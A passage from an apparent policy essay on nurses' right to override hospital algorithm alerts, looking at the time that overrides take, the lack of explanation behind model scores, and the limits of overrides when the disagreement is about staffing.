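Time also affects whether a nurse uses her right to override an alert. Drawing the blood might take five minutes. Overriding properly means examining the patient, reading through the chart, perhaps calling the physician, and writing down her reason, which could take 15. With three such alerts on a shift, overriding takes an extra half hour away from her other patients. A sensible nurse will often draw the blood even when she doubts the alert and isn't afraid of reprisal. Hospitals could shorten the process without any new law by offering a quick reply in the EHR, as San Diego does.

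A nurse's reasons for overriding an alert depend on what she knows. Beebe had no explanation of the alert for her leukemia patient, and a legal right to disagree would not have given her one. The federal bill requires training on a model's general weaknesses, which would help if it mentioned leukemia but wouldn't show which readings set off that alert. Without those readings, a nurse with the right to override must either trust a number she can't check or guess that it's wrong.

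The right to override is weakest where the disagreement is about staffing, because overriding an acuity score doesn't put another nurse on the ward. At $40 an hour, the rate Mills Rodrigo gives for a registered nurse, one more nurse around the clock costs about $350,000 a year in wages. A hospital can respect every clinical override and still decline to pay for the extra nurse, unless a rule such as California's ratios requires it to.
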